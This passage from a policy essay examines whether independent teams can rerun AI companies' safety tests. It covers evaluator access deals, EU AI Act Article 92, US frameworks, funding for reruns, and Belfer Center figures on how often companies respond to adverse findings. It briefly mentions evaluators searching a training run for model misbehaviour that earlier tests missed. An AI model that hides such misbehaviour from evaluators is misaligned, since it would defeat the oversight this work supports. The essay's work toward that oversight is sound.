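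The current offers mostly promise reviews and new tests. None of the five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter mentions repeating a company's test. Transluce may review OpenAI's tests, read transcripts of past runs and use some of its own tools and tests on the models, but its published terms do not say that it will repeat any of OpenAI's runs. OpenAI's plan for METR, which Mowshowitz quotes, lets METR set its own priorities in searching OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests missed. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success.)

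An evaluator with six weeks will probably learn more from running new tests than from confirming numbers that the company has little reason to falsify. But the evaluator will already have a model, the company's tests and transcripts, and free computing, which is nearly everything a rerun requires. Repeating even a random sample of the company's tests would take a small part of the time and would show whether the rest of its numbers are reliable.

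Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that access leads to useful results. An evaluator's six weeks in OpenAI's office give readers evidence only if they produce a result with a method readers can assess, and preferably one that another team can repeat. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

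### What the law requires

The European Union has the nearest thing to a right of re-examination. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance with the Act when the company's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026.

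Article 92 would allow the Commission to rerun a company's safety test but does not require it to. It does not help a university researcher who doubts a score, because only the Commission can start an evaluation. Officials also have to protect trade secrets, so a rerun could influence a decision in Brussels without the public seeing the numbers.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act covers method in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, evaluations should be valid and reproducible. The chapter defines reproducibility much as the National Academies do and lists successful reproduction by an independent party as one form of evidence. A company can offer other evidence instead, such as peer review, so the code encourages reruns but does not guarantee them.

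The code goes further on access. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. As written, these commitments meet much of the sixth condition for the evaluators a company admits, but the company still decides which applicants to admit.

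American rules are weaker and much less clear. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The White House did not publish the framework, and more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release, according to Gold (2026), *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework provides for repeating a company's tests, or whether anyone may publish the results.

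Several companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under such a pledge, the company still decides which auditor to work with, on which model and for how long.

Government testers also depend on the developer's consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic could still sell the model in Britain, whereas a party in a criminal case that refused to produce evidence it meant to rely on could be barred from using it.

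The American testers' independence has also come into question. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, apparently CAISI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This matters because CAISI has done some of the best reruns. Its results on GLM-5.2 are easy to trust because anyone with the weights can repeat the public tests, but trusting its results from private tests, or from American models with their filters off, depends much more on its reputation.

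### Who would pay, and who would get the credit

Few people rerun a test, even where anyone may. Nearly all the scores that Reuel and colleagues examined came from only one party. Many of the models and tests are open to the public, so a lack of permission cannot fully explain this.

The computing is often affordable. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run, repeating a test of 500 program repairs four times would cost less than $4,000. Long agent tests that use hundreds of millions of tokens cost far more. The largest expense is usually the time of people who can get the software to run and work out why two scores differ.

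Researchers get little for that time. A rerun that confirms a score is useful but dull, and a journal would probably prefer a new benchmark. If the rerun contradicts the score, it starts a dispute with a company that knows the model better and may control the evaluator's access to the next one. The ACM's reproducibility badges go on the original paper, so they reward the people whose work passed the check. ADARE gives badges to active contributors, and the EvalEval Coalition keeps every tester's result under the tester's name, so rerunners get at least some credit from these two groups.

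Each possible source of money has a drawback. Developers have the most money but also the strongest interest in the outcome. According to a headline in The Next Web, which Stan links to, Anthropic is paying the first firm it chose as an embedded evaluator, and Anthropic itself said this was not how it should work. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow payment as long as it did not depend on the findings, and wants funding that continues when the findings are unwelcome. Charitable foundations could provide that, but Bak-Coleman objects that some donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Governments can pay for reruns out of taxes, but testers who answer to a minister may be pressured about what to test.

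A competitor's motive is closest to a defence lawyer's. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, the two companies nearly agreed to test each other's models. Each has the skill, the computers and a commercial reason to find the other's mistakes. But they would be testing by agreement, and each would know that a harsh report might get a harsh one in return. Both also have an interest in persuading governments that AI companies can supervise one another. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 come nearer to an adversarial check, since Z.ai could not prevent them or retaliate by refusing access.

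Customers may be a better source of funding for reruns. A bank about to let an AI agent handle payments, or an insurer covering the agent's mistakes, loses money if a published safety score is wrong, and neither needs the rerun to produce a novel result. Before signing, they could require the seller to let a tester of their choice repeat the relevant tests, much as a house buyer hires a surveyor. This would work best for large customers and ordinary product risks. It would do little to protect people who aren't customers, such as the victims of an attack carried out with a model's help.

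### Whether companies act on the findings

A successful challenge in court has an immediate effect. In *People v. Hillary*, the judge excluded the STRmix result and the prosecution had to go on without it. But an AI evaluator who finds a serious fault usually has to hope the company will act on it.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence that companies do. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

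| Outcome | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate company response on record | 25 of 179 | 14% |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 of 179 | 86% |
| Adverse findings that policymakers took up | 40 of 211 | 19% |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 of 211 | 0.5% |

A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company said publicly that the finding had prompted it. A company that quietly fixed a fault the week after an evaluator reported it would fall among the 154. The true rate of response is therefore probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside assessments have shaped its decisions about releasing models. The Belfer figures are consistent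 with that, but they show that the public can seldom trace a decision back to a finding. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, also signed the forum's letter and so had already argued for stronger outside evaluation.

The analysis covers all outside findings without separating reruns from new tests, so it cannot show whether a company is more likely to act when a second team has confirmed a fault. One might expect so, since a company can dismiss a single report as the product of an odd prompt or a faulty grader. That excuse would be much harder to defend if a second team got the same result from the same package.

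Outside tests have changed what developers say, as the lower scores later issued for Reflection 70B show. It is much harder to find a rerun that changed a decision about whether to release a frontier model. The Belfer researchers conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on the regulation of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, could make companies respond more consistently. For reruns, the most useful of these would require a company to explain publicly, within a fixed time, any material difference between its own safety test result and the result an independent team got by repeating the test.
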